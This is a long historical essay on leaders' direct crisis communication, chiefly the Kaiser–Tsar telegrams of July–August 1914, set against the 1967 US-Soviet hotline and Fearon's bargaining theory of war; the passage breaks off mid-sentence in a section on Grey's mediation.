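# Crisis communication between leaders: the 1914 telegrams, the 1967 hotline and a crisis over AI projects

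## How leaders exchanged messages in 1914 and 1967, and what a message can change

Crisis communication is the exchange of messages between governments while a dispute threatens to become a war. Most messages go through ambassadors and foreign ministries. Sometimes leaders also have a direct channel, which lets them or officials they name exchange messages without going through ambassadors. In the last days of July 1914, the German Kaiser and the Russian Tsar telegraphed each other personally, and on 1 August Germany declared war on Russia. In June 1967, Washington and Moscow used their hotline, a written link dating from 1963, for the first time in a crisis, and both stayed out of the war in the Middle East. The comparison has had a practical use since September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, in which the malfunction, theft or misuse of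 an AI system, or loss of control over one, could harm another country.

### The two crises

The July Crisis began on 28 June 1914, when Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and asked its ally Germany for backing. On 5 July Kaiser Wilhelm II promised it, even if it meant war with Russia, which saw itself as the protector of the Slavs. At 6 p.m. on 23 July the Austro-Hungarian envoy in Belgrade delivered a 48-hour ultimatum. Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, published by 1914-1918-online, shows that ministers in Vienna had chosen terms they expected Serbia to refuse. They had also timed the delivery for when the French president was leaving St Petersburg by sea, so that he and the Tsar could not discuss it in person. Serbia accepted nearly every demand, but Austria-Hungary still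 declared war on 28 July. Russia, France's ally, ordered general mobilization on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and Britain entered the war on 4 August, after German troops invaded Belgium.

Mobilization is why leaders had so little time in the last week. It meant calling up reserves and moving an army to its war positions on a fixed timetable, and an army that started late risked meeting an enemy already in place. Germany was under the most pressure because it expected to fight both France and Russia, and it planned to send most of its army west first, through Luxembourg and Belgium, while Russia was still assembling its forces. Each day of Russian mobilization reduced the time the German generals had counted on. Russian ministers insisted that their army could mobilize and then stand still, but the German plan included no such pause. Henry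 Kissinger called these alliances and timetables a "doomsday machine", as quoted by History News Network, and the description fits Germany better than Russia.

The Six-Day War lasted from 5 to 10 June 1967. Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, diplomacy had failed to reopen them, and on the morning of 5 June Israel struck Egypt's forces first. The fighting soon spread to Jordan and Syria, and Israel won on every front. The Soviet Union backed Egypt and Syria. The United States leaned towards Israel, but EBSCO's *Six-Day War* says that President Lyndon Johnson had told the Israelis to expect no American help if they attacked first. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, feared Soviet intervention. False reports also did harm. Before the war, the Soviet leadership believed an unfounded story that Israeli tanks were advancing towards Syria. Egypt later made a false charge that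 American forces were operating in support of Israel, after which several Arab states broke off relations with Washington, according to the US State Department. Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged twenty hotline messages in the six days, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange. The first reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June.

### How a message travelled in 1914

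Diplomatic telegrams in 1914 travelled quickly by wire, but preparing and delivering them was slow. *British Documents on the Origins of the War, 1898-1914* (Gooch and Temperley, 1926) contains the British Foreign Office's own telegrams and an account of how the office handled them. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, drafted the more important political papers himself, usually by hand. Clerks put the approved text into cipher, and the office passed it to the Post Office to send. The embassy deciphered it, and the ambassador conveyed the contents to the host country's foreign minister in conversation or in a written note. The answer came back by the same steps in reverse.

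The hour of receipt on an incoming telegram seems to mark when a clerk began to decipher it, so a message could be in the building for a while before it was recorded as received. This matters to anyone trying to time the crisis. The text also did not always arrive intact. On 19 July Grey received a telegram from his ambassador in St Petersburg about a possible guarantee of Asian territories. One group of the cipher was unreadable in the sentence where the ambassador described asking the Russians to be more concrete.

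This was still very quick by older standards. Steury (2004), reviewing David Nickles's *Under the Wire*, a book on the telegraph and diplomacy, writes that the telegraph cut delivery times from weeks or months to less than a day. Foreign ministries used the speed to control their ambassadors more closely, but they lost the delay that had once given tempers time to cool. Some messages still went by letter to save money. On 13 July 1914 the American vice-consul general in Budapest, under orders to be frugal, mailed his warnings of war to Washington. The letter arrived on 27 July, one day before Austria-Hungary declared war. Telegrams were also not private, because commercial companies owned the cables and governments routinely collected copies of the telegrams that left their territory.

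Historians disagree about how much harm the speed of the telegrams did. In *Cousins on the Brink*, Žukas (2026) follows recent work arguing that the flood of telegrams added to confusion and anxiety, and cites the French ambassador in St Petersburg, Maurice Paléologue, whose head was spinning from them by 27 July. Steury points out that Vienna took more than three weeks to issue its ultimatum, which hardly suggests that the crisis moved too fast for leaders to think. Both can be right, because they describe different weeks. Leaders also depended on their ambassadors to report what other governments were thinking, and a Wilson Center paper counts the failure of that reporting among the breakdowns of 1914.

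Monarchs could partly get round all this. Wilhelm and Tsar Nicholas II telegraphed each other in English, signing as "Willy" and "Nicky", although French was still the usual language of diplomacy. Wilhelm was a grandson of Queen Victoria and Nicholas had married one of her granddaughters, so both were fluent. But officials on both sides vetted and shaped the texts, as Christopher Clark and other historians in Žukas's survey stress, and the ambassadors went on delivering messages of their own. On 29 July Nicholas asked Wilhelm to explain why the German ambassador's message that day had such a different tone from his own (text in Facing History & Ourselves' *A Last-Ditch Effort to Prevent a War*).

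### Why two sides fight a war that both would rather avoid

A message can arrive promptly, intact and in a friendly tone and still change nothing. The standard explanation comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the puzzle of why wars happen at all. Both sides know beforehand that war will destroy lives and wealth, so some settlement ought to suit both better than fighting.

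Fearon's example is a division of $100. Two players may agree on a split, or either may pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. In general, let the stake be 1, let *p* be the chance that the first side wins, and let *a* and *b* be what war would cost the first and second side. Every settlement that gives the first side a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both than war. This range exists because fighting is costly. The puzzle is why governments fail to find a settlement within it, and Fearon thinks two explanations hold up for rational governments.

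One is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own plans or strength that the other cannot see. If both players in the example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of the $100 will satisfy both. In principle they could solve this by sharing what they know, but each also wants a good share of the money and so has a reason to misstate it. A government may exaggerate its willingness to fight to win concessions, conceal a strength that would be more useful as a surprise, or hide its plans to avoid looking like the aggressor.

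Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, did warn the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have issued the warning whether or not it meant to fight, so Berlin learned little from it. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, avoided asking the British blunt questions because they would have exposed how firmly Germany stood behind Austria-Hungary. This concealment misled Grey, who may not have grasped until 29 July that he needed to warn Germany more strongly.

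Sazonov's warning was close to what theorists call cheap talk, a statement that involves no expense or risk for the sender, so that honest and dishonest senders can both make it. An example is a house buyer telling the seller "this is my last offer." A costly signal is an act or statement that a dishonest sender would find expensive or risky to imitate. If the buyer puts down a deposit that the seller keeps should the sale fall through, the seller has some evidence that the buyer is serious.

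Fearon uses a small model to prove that cheap talk is weak. One state makes a demand, and a second state either accepts it or fights. Suppose the second state can first announce what it would fight for. If tough words led to a smaller demand, every state would use them, whatever its real resolve. The first state therefore makes the same demand it would have made without the announcement, and the risk of war does not change.

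The result has limits that matter a good deal for direct channels. Messages can be credible when two governments face similar disputes repeatedly and have reputations to protect. They also work when the two governments' interests coincide. If neither side wants to attack unless the other is about to, a plain message should settle the matter, and Fearon finds it far-fetched that two governments would fail to resolve it this way. A rumour of tanks that do not exist seems to be a problem of this kind, provided the government receiving the denial has no reason to suspect a lie.

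When their interests clash, governments have to back their words by accepting some sacrifice or risk. Fearon names five common ways to do this: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making statements that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved false. How much the recipient should change its mind depends on how much more likely a resolute sender is than a bluffer to send the signal. But the most convincing signals are often convincing because they are dangerous. Mobilization was such a signal in 1914, and because leaders believed that striking first brought large advantages, a few signals of this kind were enough to commit both sides to war.

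The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it later, even if both prefer it now. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. The same problem arises in the $100 example if whoever strikes first wins four times out of five. A surprise attack is then worth $60 to either player, so each needs more than $60 to leave the other alone, and no division of $100 can satisfy both, even if they are completely honest with each other.

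Fearon doubts that July 1914 was ever that stark, since the same leaders had lived for years at peace with the same weapons. A slower version fits better, in which German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might well have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid being attacked, but once it had grown stronger, nothing would have forced it to keep the promise. Fearon judges that this problem made Berlin much more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause one. Powell (2006) later broadened the idea, arguing that disputes over things that can't be divided, which Fearon had treated as a separate and weaker explanation, are also commitment problems.

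Fearon's account is weaker for 1914 because it assumes that everyone would have preferred a settlement. Mombauer, in 1914-1918-online, describes a meeting in Vienna on 7 July at which all the ministers except the Hungarian prime minister held that a purely diplomatic success would be worthless, even if it humiliated Serbia. Fearon's account can explain part of this. Wilhelm told Nicholas on 29 July that Austria knew from experience how unreliable Serbian promises on paper were, and a government that believes this of its neighbour has a commitment problem. But Fearon deliberately leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who do not suffer the losses from the wars they order, and he grants that both matter in practice. A message can do little to change the mind of a recipient who wants the war.

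### Four questions to put to a message

Bethmann Hollweg eventually tried to restrain Austria-Hungary, but it had already declared war on Serbia and would not stop.

On 24 July 1914, Paléologue, the French ambassador, offered the Russians support for their plans to defend Serbia without first checking with Paris, so his offer may not have represented his government's position.

A message's effect can depend on whether the recipient believes it. When the German ambassador in London began to report on 26 July 1914 that Britain might side with France and Russia, Bethmann Hollweg suspected that the British thought German firmness was a bluff and were bluffing back.

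It also matters whether the sender can deliver what the message promises. Grey could not have pledged British help to France in July 1914 even if he had wanted to, because the cabinet was divided until Germany moved against Belgium.

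## The telegrams between the Kaiser and the Tsar, 29 July to 1 August 1914

Kaiser Wilhelm II and his cousin Tsar Nicholas II sent each other ten telegrams in four days, five each. *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, a reprint of the English texts, gives the time of most of them. The first left the Tsar's palace at Peterhof, outside St Petersburg, at 1 a.m. on 29 July, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. The last left Berlin at about 10:30 p.m. on 1 August, after Germany had declared war on Russia. Between these two telegrams, Nicholas withdrew an order for general mobilization after reading a telegram from Wilhelm, and Wilhelm concluded from one of Nicholas's telegrams that Nicholas had deceived him.

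### Two appeals that crossed

Nicholas began "Am glad you are back", because Wilhelm had returned on 27 July from a cruise in the North Sea. He wrote that Austria-Hungary had declared an "ignoble war" on a weak country and that he fully shared Russia's indignation. He expected the pressure on him to become overwhelming very soon and to force him into "extreme measures which will lead to war", and he begged Wilhelm to "stop your allies from going too far". At the very start of the exchange, Nicholas was candidly warning a possible enemy that he might not be able to hold his own side back.

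Wilhelm's first telegram left Berlin at 1:45 a.m., so it crossed with Nicholas's. Žukas describes Nicholas's message as a reply, but the timing makes that unlikely, and nothing in it responds to what Wilhelm had written. On 28 July the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had taken up a suggestion from the German military attaché in Russia that the two monarchs write to each other directly. The German Foreign Office drafted Wilhelm's telegram, and he adjusted it. He appealed to the common interest of all sovereigns in punishing the archduke's murderers, and wrote that he was using his "utmost influence" to bring the Austrians to a satisfactory understanding with Russia.

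The two men were already writing about different things. Nicholas wanted Germany to restrain Austria-Hungary in Serbia. Wilhelm offered to smooth relations between Austria-Hungary and Russia, which left Austria-Hungary free to act against Serbia. This was settled German policy. In *The German White-Book* (1914), the German Foreign Office stated as a principle that mediation could cover a quarrel between Vienna and St Petersburg but not the one between Vienna and Belgrade. Wilhelm was also an odd mediator, since three weeks earlier he had promised to support Austria-Hungary in a war against Russia.

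### A friendly telegram and a threatening ambassador

Wilhelm answered Nicholas's appeal at 6:30 p.m. on 29 July. He rejected the phrase "ignoble war". He wrote that Austria-Hungary had declared it wanted no Serbian territory, so it was "quite possible for Russia to remain a spectator" and spare Europe a horrible war. He added that Russian military measures would be a calamity and would "jeopardize my position as mediator".

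At almost the same hour, the German ambassador, Count Pourtalès, delivered a harsher message to Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister. *Die Krisis* (Bülow, 1922), a defence of German policy based on the published documents, puts the meeting between 6 and 7 p.m. On Bethmann Hollweg's instructions, Pourtalès warned that if Russia continued its mobilization measures, Germany would have to mobilize too, and a European war could then hardly be stopped. Sazonov, very agitated, took this as a threat. He telegraphed Paris and London that Russia could not do what Germany wanted and could now only speed up its armaments and assume that war was probably inevitable.

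Nicholas wrote to Wilhelm again at 8:20 p.m. He thanked Wilhelm for a "conciliatory and friendly" telegram, complained that the ambassador's official message "was conveyed in a very different tone", and asked him to explain the difference.

Bülow thinks that Sazonov invented the difference and gave the Tsar a false account of what Pourtalès had said. He argues that both messages warned against Russian mobilization, and that official telegrams are naturally stiffer than letters between monarchs. The texts do not fully support him, because Wilhelm had written that Russian measures would spoil his mediation, while Pourtalès had said that they would make Germany mobilize. Nicholas had received two messages from Berlin within hours, one regretful and one threatening, and it was sensible to ask which of them counted. Wilhelm replied the next day that the ambassador's language could not possibly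 have contradicted his own.

The same telegram of 8:20 p.m. contained the only concrete proposal for a settlement that either man made in the exchange. Nicholas wrote that "it would be right" to hand the dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia "to the Hague conference". He meant the system for arbitrating disputes between states that had grown out of the peace conference held at The Hague in 1899 on his initiative. The Serbian government had already offered, at the end of its answer to the ultimatum on 25 July, to let the Hague tribunal or the great powers decide.

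Karl Kautsky's *The Guilt of William Hohenzollern* reproduces the notes Wilhelm made in the margin of his copy. Kautsky, a socialist, had edited the German government's documents on the outbreak of the war. Wilhelm wrote "Now then!!" beside the request for an explanation and put a single exclamation mark beside the mention of the Hague. Bethmann Hollweg at once told Pourtalès to clear up the "alleged discrepancy" with Sazonov and added that the Hague was of course out of the question. Wilhelm did not mention the Hague in his own answer to Nicholas.

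Kautsky calls arbitration the direct way to peace, but the proposal would very probably have failed in Vienna. Austria-Hungary had gone to war to avoid this sort of settlement and had already turned down a British plan for a conference of ambassadors. Germany had said on 27 July that it could not bring its ally before a European tribunal. Still, Wilhelm had offered to mediate, and he did not even discuss the one proposal that the other side put to him.

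### The mobilization order withdrawn and restored

Russian policy was changing faster than the telegrams showed. On the evening of 28 July, when news of the war on Serbia arrived, Sazonov pressed Nicholas to mobilize the whole army. Nicholas feared that this would provoke Germany and allowed mobilization only in the districts facing Austria-Hungary. On the 29th he gave in to pressure from Sazonov and the generals and signed an order for general mobilization. The Russian chief of the general staff, according to Bülow, had that order in his pocket at 3 p.m. when he gave the German military attaché his word of honour that Russia had not yet called up a single man or horse. The attaché already had reports of reservists joining their units in Warsaw and Vilna, and he told Berlin that he regarded the conversation as an attempt to mislead him.

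Wilhelm's telegram of 6:30 p.m. reached the Tsar that evening. Žukas, citing Christopher Clark's history of the crisis, reports that within twenty minutes Nicholas withdrew the order for general mobilization and went back to mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone. The exact timing is unclear, since Žukas puts the withdrawal before the Tsar's own telegram of 8:20 p.m., while Bülow puts it in the night of 29 to 30 July. There is better evidence that Wilhelm's telegram prompted the withdrawal. Prince Trubetzkoy, one of the Tsar's aides, told a German general at court that the telegram had made a deep impression on Nicholas, and thanked God that it had come.

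The telegram worked even though Wilhelm had conceded nothing. He had defended the war on Serbia and told Russia to stay out, but he had also written that he wanted peace and was still pressing for an understanding. Nicholas had signed the order that same day against his own inclination, and the telegram gave him a reason to do what he had wanted to do on the 28th.

It is less clear how much changed outside the palace. Citing evidence from the later trial of the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, Bülow writes that Nicholas telephoned Sukhomlinov and the chief of staff that night and told them to cancel general mobilization, and that the two generals agreed not to obey. If that is right, Wilhelm's telegram changed the Tsar's mind and his orders but not what the Russian army was doing. Bülow was writing to clear Germany of blame, and courtroom testimony from generals about disobeying a fallen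 emperor should be treated with some caution. Žukas, who wrote a century later and did not share Bülow's aim, treats the cancellation as real but temporary, and on either account it lasted less than a day.

Sazonov and the generals spent 30 July undoing the effect of the Kaiser's telegram on the Tsar. Pourtalès, the German ambassador, reported that day that the telegram had had its effect, but that Sazonov was working hard to keep the Tsar firm. According to Žukas, Sazonov argued that Germany had rebuffed everything Russia had done to keep the peace, that no hope remained, and that the army had to be ready. Pourtalès had helped his case the evening before by warning that Germany would mobilize unless Russia stopped. Because Germany made no matching demand on Austria-Hungary, the threat looked to Sazonov like proof that Berlin was backing Vienna. Nicholas gave in by midday, according to Žukas,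 and the American historian Sidney Fay dated the telegram that started the mobilization to 6 p.m.

Nicholas did not tell Wilhelm that he had ordered the whole army to mobilize, and sent him nothing between the early hours of 30 July and the afternoon of the 31st. Sazonov also went on discussing a formula for peace with Pourtalès on the 30th without mentioning the mobilization. The French had advised their ally to avoid anything that might give Germany a pretext, and Bülow suspects that this explains the secrecy. The secrecy ended on the morning of 31 July, when the call-up notices were on every street corner in St Petersburg. Even the Russian ambassador in Berlin had heard nothing. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told the House of Commons that he had learned of the mobilization from Germany, not Russia. Wilhelm said on 1 August that it had taken him completely by surprise.

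### "Decided five days ago"

Nicholas sent his last message before this silence from Peterhof at 1:20 a.m. on 30 July, a few hours after he had cancelled the general order. He plainly meant it to reassure. He thanked Wilhelm for his quick answer and said he was sending an aide, Tatishchev, with instructions. He said the military measures "which have now come into force were decided five days ago", as a defence against Austria's preparations. He hoped they would not interfere with Wilhelm's part as mediator, and he asked for "strong pressure on Austria".

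Nicholas meant the measures against Austria-Hungary. Russia had begun secret preparations in several military districts on 24 July. Žukas calls these a partial mobilization, but on 27 July Sukhomlinov gave the German attaché his word that he had called up no reserves, and said that four districts would mobilize if Austrian troops crossed the Serbian border. So "decided" and "come into force" probably referred to two separate steps, a decision in principle around the 25th and an order on the 29th. To Nicholas, the earlier date made the decision less alarming, because it showed that he was not reacting to anything Germany had done.

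Wilhelm read the Tsar's telegram that morning as a confession that Russia had used the days of mediation to get ahead. He reasoned that if the measures were five days old, Nicholas had already set them going when he begged for help on the 29th. Wilhelm wrote in the margin that the Tsar had "simply tricked us with his call for help", that he must now mobilize as well, and that his own mediation was over, according to a translation that Lupşor's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams* takes from the political scientist John Stoessinger. The blog post *Countdown to World War I July 30 1914* (Daily Kos, 2014) quotes another version, in which the Tsar had been "mobilizing behind my back" without waiting for the mediation to take effect.

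Wilhelm went much further in another long note on a report from Pourtalès, which Kautsky prints in full. Sazonov had told the ambassador that Russia could no longer cancel its mobilization. Wilhelm asked why, in that case, the Tsar had appealed to him without mentioning it. He decided that Nicholas had written only for form's sake, to quiet his conscience. He was now certain that England, Russia and France had agreed to use the Serbian quarrel as a pretext for "a war of destruction against us". Kautsky attributes Wilhelm's state of mind chiefly to other news, above all a warning from Grey that Britain might not stay out of a war involving France. That is probably right, and it helps to explain how one clause in a friendly telegram could lead him to such conclusions.

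Some of Wilhelm's complaint was fair. Nicholas had not mentioned any preparations in his first appeal, and his generals were giving assurances, on their word of honour, that their own orders contradicted. But Russia had not hidden the measures against Austria-Hungary, which were what angered Wilhelm. Sazonov announced them to Pourtalès at midday on 29 July, and the Russian government officially notified Berlin the same day. Hours after Wilhelm's outburst, Nicholas agreed to a further mobilization, which Russia did conceal.

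Wilhelm did not carry out the threats in his notes. Germany did not mobilize on 30 July, and he sent Nicholas another telegram, still presenting himself as a mediator. He said that Russia's mobilization against Austria-Hungary would endanger or even ruin his role, and that "the whole weight of the decision" between peace and war now rested on Nicholas alone. Bethmann Hollweg had prepared this telegram, and its last lines read as though he was writing for a wider public as well as for Nicholas at Peterhof.

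Sources disagree on the hour of this telegram. The usual English collections print 1:20 a.m. on 30 July, the same minute as Nicholas's message about the five days, while Žukas gives 3:30 p.m. The later hour fits the text better, because Wilhelm refers to a communication "by you & your Government" about mobilizing against Austria-Hungary, and Nicholas had not written to him about any measures in force until 1:20 that morning. When it was 3:30 p.m. in Berlin it was 4:30 in St Petersburg, and on Žukas's timing Nicholas had agreed to general mobilization some hours before. If so, Wilhelm's gravest warning to him would have come too late to affect the decision.

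### The last two days

On 31 July the telegrams crossed again, both leaving at about 2 p.m. Germany had received official word of Russia's general mobilization that morning and had declared a state of imminent war, the last step before its own mobilization. Wilhelm wrote that he had done his utmost for peace, that responsibility for the disaster "will not be laid at my door", and that Nicholas could still avert it by stopping his military measures. He invoked the friendship for Russia that his dying grandfather had passed on to him.

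Nicholas thanked Wilhelm warmly for his mediation and said it was beginning to give him hope. He wrote that it was "technically impossible" to stop Russia's military preparations, but that Russia was far from wanting war. He gave his "solemn word" that his troops would take no provocative action as long as the talks with Austria-Hungary over Serbia continued.

The Tsar's promise was the most important in the exchange, but Sazonov soon explained its limits. When Pourtalès called on him at midnight with a German ultimatum, Sazonov argued that the Tsar's word of honour ought to satisfy Berlin, but added that it held only while there was still a prospect of settling the differences between Austria-Hungary and Russia. Pourtalès asked whether Russia would keep the peace if no agreement came. Sazonov could not say yes, and Pourtalès answered that nobody could then blame Germany for refusing to let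 Russia get further ahead in mobilizing. A sincere promise of this kind was little use to the German generals, who feared facing a fully assembled Russian army on the day the talks broke down.

The ultimatum gave Russia twelve hours to stop all measures against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Kautsky noticed that Bethmann Hollweg sent almost the same text to France, but with an extra sentence saying that mobilization inevitably meant war. The version for Russia threatened only mobilization. Kautsky could not decide whether the General Staff wanted to keep the Russians unsuspecting or the chancellor wanted to leave room for a peaceful settlement. Pourtalès had given stronger warnings earlier in the week, so Sazonov at least should have understood that German mobilization meant war, but Nicholas apparently did not. At 2 p.m. on 1 August, two hours after the deadline, he telegraphed that he understood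 that Wilhelm was "obliged to mobilise", but asked him to promise in return, as Nicholas had done the day before, that "these measures do not mean war".

By then Bethmann Hollweg had already telegraphed Germany's declaration of war to Pourtalès, at 12:52 p.m., for delivery that afternoon. Wilhelm ordered mobilization at 5 p.m. At 7 p.m. Russian time Pourtalès asked Sazonov three times whether Russia would meet the German demand, was refused each time, and handed over the declaration. In his haste he left in both wordings of the reason for war, one for each answer Sazonov might have given.

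The last telegram of the exchange was a reply to Nicholas's message. Bethmann Hollweg laid it before the Kaiser at 9:45 that evening, and the Foreign Office handed it in at the telegraph office at 10:30. Signed "Willy", the telegram demanded an "immediate affirmative clear and unmistakable answer" as the only way to avoid endless misery, and requested that Russian troops on no account cross the German frontier. It did not mention that the two countries were at war. Sazonov telephoned Pourtalès, who was packing to leave, and asked him how to interpret it. Pourtalès could only suggest that his emperor had sent the telegram the day before. Kautsky's explanation is that Wilhelm and his advisers had lost their heads.

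### How Berlin published the telegrams

The German government published most of the exchange within days. It presented a memorandum on the origins of the war to the Reichstag on 3 August, and the authorized English translation of the White Book is titled *How Russia and her Ruler betrayed Germany's confidence and thereby caused the European War*. The telegrams were central to the German case, in which Wilhelm works for peace at the Tsar's request, repeatedly warns him about mobilization, and finds Russia mobilizing against him while its generals deny it.

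The Foreign Office left out of its book the telegram in which Nicholas proposed taking the dispute to the Hague. Kautsky writes that the editors "forgot" it (the inverted commas are his), and the way they printed Wilhelm's answer suggests that they left it out deliberately. The printed answer starts with Pourtalès's instructions and omits the opening lines, in which Wilhelm gave thanks for the telegram and defended his ambassador's language. Those lines would have made readers wonder what the Tsar had complained about. Leaving out the Tsar's telegram also protected the book's claim that Germany had supported in Vienna "every proposal" which offered hope of a peaceful solution.

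The hours in the English edition are wrong in several places too.

| Sender | Sent | Hour in the White Book |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas | 29 July, 1:00 a.m. | 29 July, 1 p.m. |
| Wilhelm | 29 July, 1:45 a.m. | 28 July, 10:45 p.m. |
| Wilhelm | 29 July, 6:30 p.m. | 29 July, 6:30 p.m. |
| Nicholas (the Hague) | 29 July, 8:20 p.m. | Telegram missing |
| Nicholas ("five days ago") | 30 July, 1:20 a.m. | 30 July, 1:20 p.m. |
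| Wilhelm ("whole weight") | 30 July, 3:30 p.m. (Žukas) | 30 July, 1 a.m. |
| Nicholas | 1 August, 2 p.m. | Two hours after the deadline |
| Wilhelm | 1 August, 10:30 p.m. | No hour |

Some of these discrepancies in the times may be innocent. A translator could easily turn one in the morning into one in the afternoon, and 10:45 p.m. may be when officials finished the first draft. Together, though, they make the Kaiser look better. Wilhelm appears to open the correspondence, with Nicholas following half a day later. Wilhelm's sternest warning seems to come well before the order for general mobilization, and before Nicholas's admission about the five days, which it probably followed. German writers made use of this. Helfferich, a leading German financier, argued in his pamphlet *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents* that the Kaiser had personally pointed out the dangers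 of mobilization at 1 a.m. on 30 July, so the Tsar could not have doubted that general mobilization meant war. That argument is much weaker if the telegram left fourteen hours later.

The missing hour on the last telegram in the table had a similar effect. The Foreign Office printed this telegram, from Wilhelm, directly after Nicholas's and before the account of German mobilization at 5 p.m., as though Wilhelm had made one more effort before acting. It then stated that Russian troops had crossed the frontier that afternoon and that "Russia began the war against us". Kautsky used the telegram to refute this, arguing that Bethmann Hollweg would hardly have asked the Tsar at 9:45 p.m. to keep his troops behind the frontier if he had known that they were across it. The first report of a crossing reached Wilhelm on the morning of 2 August.

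### What historians make of the exchange

The oldest scholarly reading, which Žukas traces to historians between the wars, is that the telegrams were a sincere but failed attempt to prevent war. Harry Elmer Barnes, who wanted to lift the blame from Germany, thought Nicholas's first telegram showed a well-meaning ruler who could not control his court and army. Fay thought much the same of the Tsar and believed Wilhelm was honestly mediating when he learned of the Russian measures. Luigi Albertini, whose study of the crisis is still among the fullest, thought Nicholas looked for a way out until the last days but lacked the will to take it. Popular accounts often go further, and Lupşor writes that the relationship between the two men could have saved Europe from war.

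In the 1960s, Fritz Fischer reversed the earlier interpretation. He argued that German leaders had accepted a European war and needed Russia to look like the aggressor, and he called the Kaiser's efforts a "theatrical performance". He thought the telegram of 30 July about the weight of the decision was written for the historical record. John Röhl, Wilhelm's biographer, extended the argument. More recently, Gordon Martel has argued that Bethmann Hollweg proposed the correspondence mainly to make Russia appear to blame.

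Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's own papers strongly support this view. On the evening of 30 July he told his ambassador in Vienna that if Austria-Hungary refused every compromise, it would be "hardly possible any longer to shift the guilt" for the war on to Russia. He explained that the Kaiser had agreed to mediate at the Tsar's request because a refusal would have aroused the suspicion that Germany wanted war. Yet even Kautsky, a critic of the imperial government, thought this message left room for doubt about whether Bethmann Hollweg cared more about peace or about blame, since he was pressing Vienna to give way.

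Nicholas wrote first, or at least independently, so Berlin did not stage the exchange. Wilhelm's marginal notes also do not fit the idea of a performance. He was not writing them for an audience, and they suggest that he believed in his own mediation and resented losing it. When he read that Sazonov had also asked the British to mediate, he wrote that he was being "shoved aside" in spite of the Tsar's appeal to him. Fischer is more convincing about the chancellor than about the Kaiser. The two could approve the same text for different reasons. Gerd Krumeich suggests that the first telegram marked a real, short-lived softening in Berlin, which is compatible with Bethmann Hollweg thinking about how the record would look.

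Most recent historians are no longer interested in whether the telegrams were sincere. Clark treats them as the work of two foreign ministries, able to delay a decision but not to change what either power was trying to do. Thomas Otte broadly agrees, and William Mulligan's book on the origins of the war gives the exchange little weight. This seems the fairest verdict on its importance, since its one measurable effect was to pause one army's mobilization for less than a day. The case that the ministries wrote the telegrams is weaker. There is good evidence that officials wrote for Wilhelm, but the message about the five days does not read as if a foreign ministry had checked it, and the Russian ministry had little reason to offer to submit the dispute to the Hague on the same evening that its head was preparing for war.

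Sean McMeekin blames the men around the Tsar and suggests that the two sovereigns might have averted war if they had been as powerful in practice as they were on paper. That is doubtful in Wilhelm's case. He had used his authority on 5 July to promise Austria-Hungary his support, and the trouble in the last days of the month was partly that the Austrians had relied on that promise.

### What each man could answer for

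Delay was not the main obstacle. Wilhelm's telegram of 29 July arrived in time for Nicholas to cancel a mobilization order he had signed that day, and faster transmission would not have made Sazonov or the generals more willing to leave it cancelled. The two rulers' direct correspondence was also not much help while Pourtalès and the Russian generals were giving the other side a different message. By the morning of 30 July, Nicholas had reason to discount Wilhelm's telegrams because Pourtalès had threatened German mobilization, and Wilhelm had reason to discount Nicholas's because Nicholas had told him that Russia's military measures had been decided five days earlier.

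Even if the two had trusted each other completely, both were promising things that depended on other people. Nicholas could order his generals to stop, but he could not hold to the order for a full day against their advice and Sazonov's. Wilhelm promised to influence Vienna, but his own chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, obstructed him. On the morning of 28 July, before he had written to Nicholas, Wilhelm read Serbia's answer to the ultimatum and decided that it removed every reason for war. He wanted the Austrians to occupy some ground near Belgrade as a pledge and go no further. Bethmann Hollweg did not pass on the full instruction, and Austria-Hungary declared war that day. Three days later the Austrian emperor, Franz Joseph, who had just heard of the Russian general mobilization, thanked Wilhelm for his mediation and told him that it was no longer possible.

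## Grey's mediation proposals and the misunderstanding of 1 August 1914

Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, was better placed to mediate than Wilhelm, who had already promised to support Austria-Hungary in a war. Britain was friendly with France and Russia, but no alliance obliged it to fight for them, and it had no quarrel in the Balkans. Grey made five proposals between 24 and 31 July. Most of those meant for Vienna went through Berlin, where the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, and his foreign secretary, Jagow, passed them on late, shortened, or with a hint that the Austrians need not take them seriously.

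### A lesson from the Balkan wars

Grey recognized the danger early but did little for nearly four weeks. By 8 July he feared that the murder of the archduke might "unexpectedly produce a general war". The next day he told the German ambassador, Prince Karl Max von Lichnowsky, that if trouble came he would follow the same policy as in the last Balkan crisis. That policy had been a conference of the great powers' ambassadors, which he chaired in London in 1912–13 while the Balkan states fought the Ottoman Empire and then one another. The great powers stayed out of those wars, and Grey gave the conference much of the credit. He therefore waited for the new dispute to become acute, when a conference would have something to settle. In mid-July the British embassy in Vienna warned him that a menacing note to Serbia was coming, and that Austria-Hungary would use force unless Serbia gave way at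 once.

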